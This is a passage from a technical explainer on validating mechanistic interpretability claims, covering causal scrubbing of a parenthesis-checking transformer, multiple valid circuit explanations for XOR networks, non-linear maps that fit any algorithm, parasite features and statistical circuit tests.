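When a component is imperfect, the name with the highest interchange accuracy is not always the best one. Suppose a head signals a borrow whenever D < D' and also, wrongly, for the pair 7, 7. We could say that the head represents the borrow but misrepresents one pair, or that it perfectly represents "D < D', or both digits are 7". The second description has higher interchange accuracy, but it makes the mistake part of the definition. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case and suggest that the simpler, less accurate description may explain more, for example because it predicts better.

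### A plausible account of a parenthesis checker

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the researcher replaces each component's output with its output on a random other input that has the same value for the named feature. For components that are unimportant under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any input. If the named features are all that matters, the expected result is unchanged performance rather than a new answer.

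Redwood Research tried this on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model is right on 99.99% of random strings. A balanced string passes two tests:

- **Count:** it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Horizon:** reading from the right, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones.

After studying the model by hand, the researchers believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 supply the count test's result and head 2.1 supplies the horizon test's. To scrub this hypothesis, they gave heads 1.0 and 2.0 activity from strings with the same count result and head 2.1 activity from a string with the same horizon result. They scored each hypothesis by the share of the loss it recovered, where 100% is the intact model and 0% is a model whose outputs come from random strings.

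| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Count and horizon tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with the horizon test split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| As above, with a better description of the attention pattern | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
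| Combined detailed account of all three heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Outputs from random strings | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The name "count test" was close but wrong. The string ")(" passes the count test, yet heads 1.0 and 2.0 treat strings like it as unbalanced. With a first score of 88%, a researcher who had tested only the simpler hypothesis would have had little reason to look for a better one.

The percentages also make the hypotheses look better than they are. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573, which counts as recovering 87% of the loss on this scale. The first hypothesis scores barely higher than that, and the combined account scores much lower. However, the scrubbed model remains very confident, so each error adds a lot to the loss. It still classifies 82% of strings correctly,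 compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The experiment therefore weakened the case for the detailed account but did not refute the broad division of labour.

Scrubbing results for the invented subtraction network would be just as easy to misread. If the researcher called the first head "borrow" and replaced its output only with activity from questions with the same borrow, 8.2% of the tens digits would be wrong. The vaguer name "reads both units digits" would score better because it allows swaps only between questions with identical units digits, so any head that depends only on those digits passes. A good scrubbing score is stronger evidence when the name leaves out a lot of information.

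### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ. At least two algorithms do this:

XOR = (a and not b) or (b and not a)

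XOR = (a or b) and not (a and b)

For single bits, the intermediate steps of the first algorithm are "greater than" and "borrow". The second algorithm uses neither.

The researchers found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent ways to name the neurons in each. They also searched the network for places where the variables of either of two candidate algorithms would pass every interchange test. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

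Two different names can correctly describe the same neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron outputs a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts the neuron as "on" above 0.5 will call it "a or b", while one who sets the cut-off at 1.5 will call it "a and b".

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations Méloux and colleagues found rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network on several logical functions reduced the number, up to about four functions.

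The argument depends on the assumptions that features are binary and that two accounts conflict whenever they differ in the algorithm or its location. The XOR example also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, which gives few chances to distinguish rival accounts. A subtraction column has 100 digit pairs, but more varied inputs may not be enough. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Those layers are only three neurons wide, though, and the circuits extend to the whole network only if its earlier layers also contain a valid circuit.

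Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who wants only to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Those who do want a unique explanation could require it to account for the neurons it leaves out as well. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. For arithmetic, rival explanations are interchangeable only if they give the same predictions for every question and intervention of interest. "Borrow" and "greater than" are not equally useful if they predict different effects for equal digits.

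Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models, with mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. A single name might then fit the computation even though its location would be ambiguous. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If that also holds for arithmetic, models that rarely make mistakes should have fewer alternative circuits.

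Separately trained networks can also differ in the circuits they use for the same task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) covers 30 recurrent networks that track whether a binary sequence contains an even or odd number of ones. All were perfectly accurate, but the smallest sufficient circuit had two hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

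Variables in trained networks rarely correspond to whole neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, for the same-or-different task, researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons in a trained network but succeeded after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. The result of an interchange test therefore depends on which maps the researcher may use between the network's activity and the variables.

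Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that calculates p, whether the first pair matches, and r, whether both pairs show the same relation. It never calculates q, whether the second pair matches, as a separate step. A map can still recover q from p and r, because q is 1 exactly when p equals r. With that map, the circuit counts as running an algorithm that finds p and q before r, even though the circuit finds r in one step.

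Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the maps can be any reversible function, however complicated, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
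- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

An interchange test that uses a flexible map can succeed even if the network doesn't use a borrow bit. For example, a layer might hold the digits 5 and 9 without comparing them. Its activity identifies the subtraction problem, so the map can compute the borrow itself. After a swap, the reverse map can produce whatever activity makes the later layers output the predicted answer.

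Beyond the theorem, Sutter and colleagues ran experiments on networks that could not do the task, which was indirect object identification. They fitted non-linear maps to Pythia models and reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. Two trained models that had not learned the task, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, also fitted the algorithm, but less closely.

One reply is that these maps overfit. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When the researchers used different names for fitting and testing, accuracy on the new names was low. A comparable check for arithmetic would be to fit the map on digit pairs without a 7, then test it on pairs that contain one. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which maps are acceptable. But other non-linear maps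 did generalise to unseen test data, so this check doesn't rule out every doubtful fit.

A second reply is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. In the Pythia models, linear maps fit better as the model's ability improved during training, but they came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively encouraging but say they can't formally justify the restriction. A linear map would also miss any feature that a network encodes non-linearly.

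Linear maps can also appear to find a feature that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes spurious features that combine two unrelated directions, one that separates inputs by some property and one that changes the output when a researcher pushes activity along it. Suppose that one direction separates borrowing from non-borrowing questions but has no role in the calculation, while another lowers the tens digit by 1. A linear map can combine them, so that a swap along the combined direction turns a difference in the first into a push along the second. The model then behaves as if it used a borrow feature. The researchers found parasite features in a syntax task and in two-digit addition.

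The misleading direction in the three-value network relied on a value that was always zero in normal use. In the new cases, the model normally uses the direction that changes the output, so a check for dormant paths could miss the problem. A researcher could instead swap only the direction that separates the inputs. If the answer no longer changes, the combined direction's effect probably came from the direction that changes the output.

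### Models with a known algorithm and statistical tests

A method is easier to judge on a model whose algorithm the researcher already knows. *Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that compiles human-readable programs into transformer weights. It recommends the compiled models as test cases for interpretability methods, but acknowledges that they are less expressive, efficient and realistic than trained transformers. *InterpBench* (2024) offers more realistic test cases, with 85 transformers trained to reproduce the circuits of compiled models and one trained on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The training forces chosen heads and MLP layers to behave like the program's variables under interchange interventions. These models are therefore less useful for judging interchange tests, because their circuits were made to be correct by the standard of those tests.

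A researcher could build a subtraction model with a known borrow head, run the automated feature search on it, and count how often the search labels that head GT. This would measure naming errors as well as location errors.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used two compiled models to check a set of statistical tests. An ideal circuit should meet three criteria:

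- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random question.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

The tests covered the compiled circuits and four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers. The four include the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

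| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, as they should if the tests work. The other circuits' failures don't make them arbitrary. The Greater-Than and indirect object circuits were more faithful to the full model than most random circuits, even random ones with 90% of the model's connections. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit without making either less faithful.

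Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass means only that the test found no significant difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference. Like the keep-only test, their tests don't show whether the names are right.

The program that assigned heuristics to neurons in Llama3-8B compared each neuron with many possible rules, which makes it more likely that some rule will match by chance. When Shi and colleagues test many connections, they apply a standard correction by dividing the significance level by the number of connections. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) recommends developing similar methods for screening thousands of neurons, and notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*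 (2025) proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with its assumptions and rival explanations stated. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies this approach to interchange tests. The guarantees remain valid even when a researcher checks results along the way and uses them to choose further swaps.

A researcher needs more swaps when the rival predictions are closer together. In the audits reported in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the amount of testing needed followed an inverse-square law, so halving the gap between predictions required about four times as much testing. In the invented subtraction network, the predictions for a true borrow head and the misnamed one differ by 13.5 percentage points on random swaps, and by 100 points on swaps where only the source question has equal units digits.
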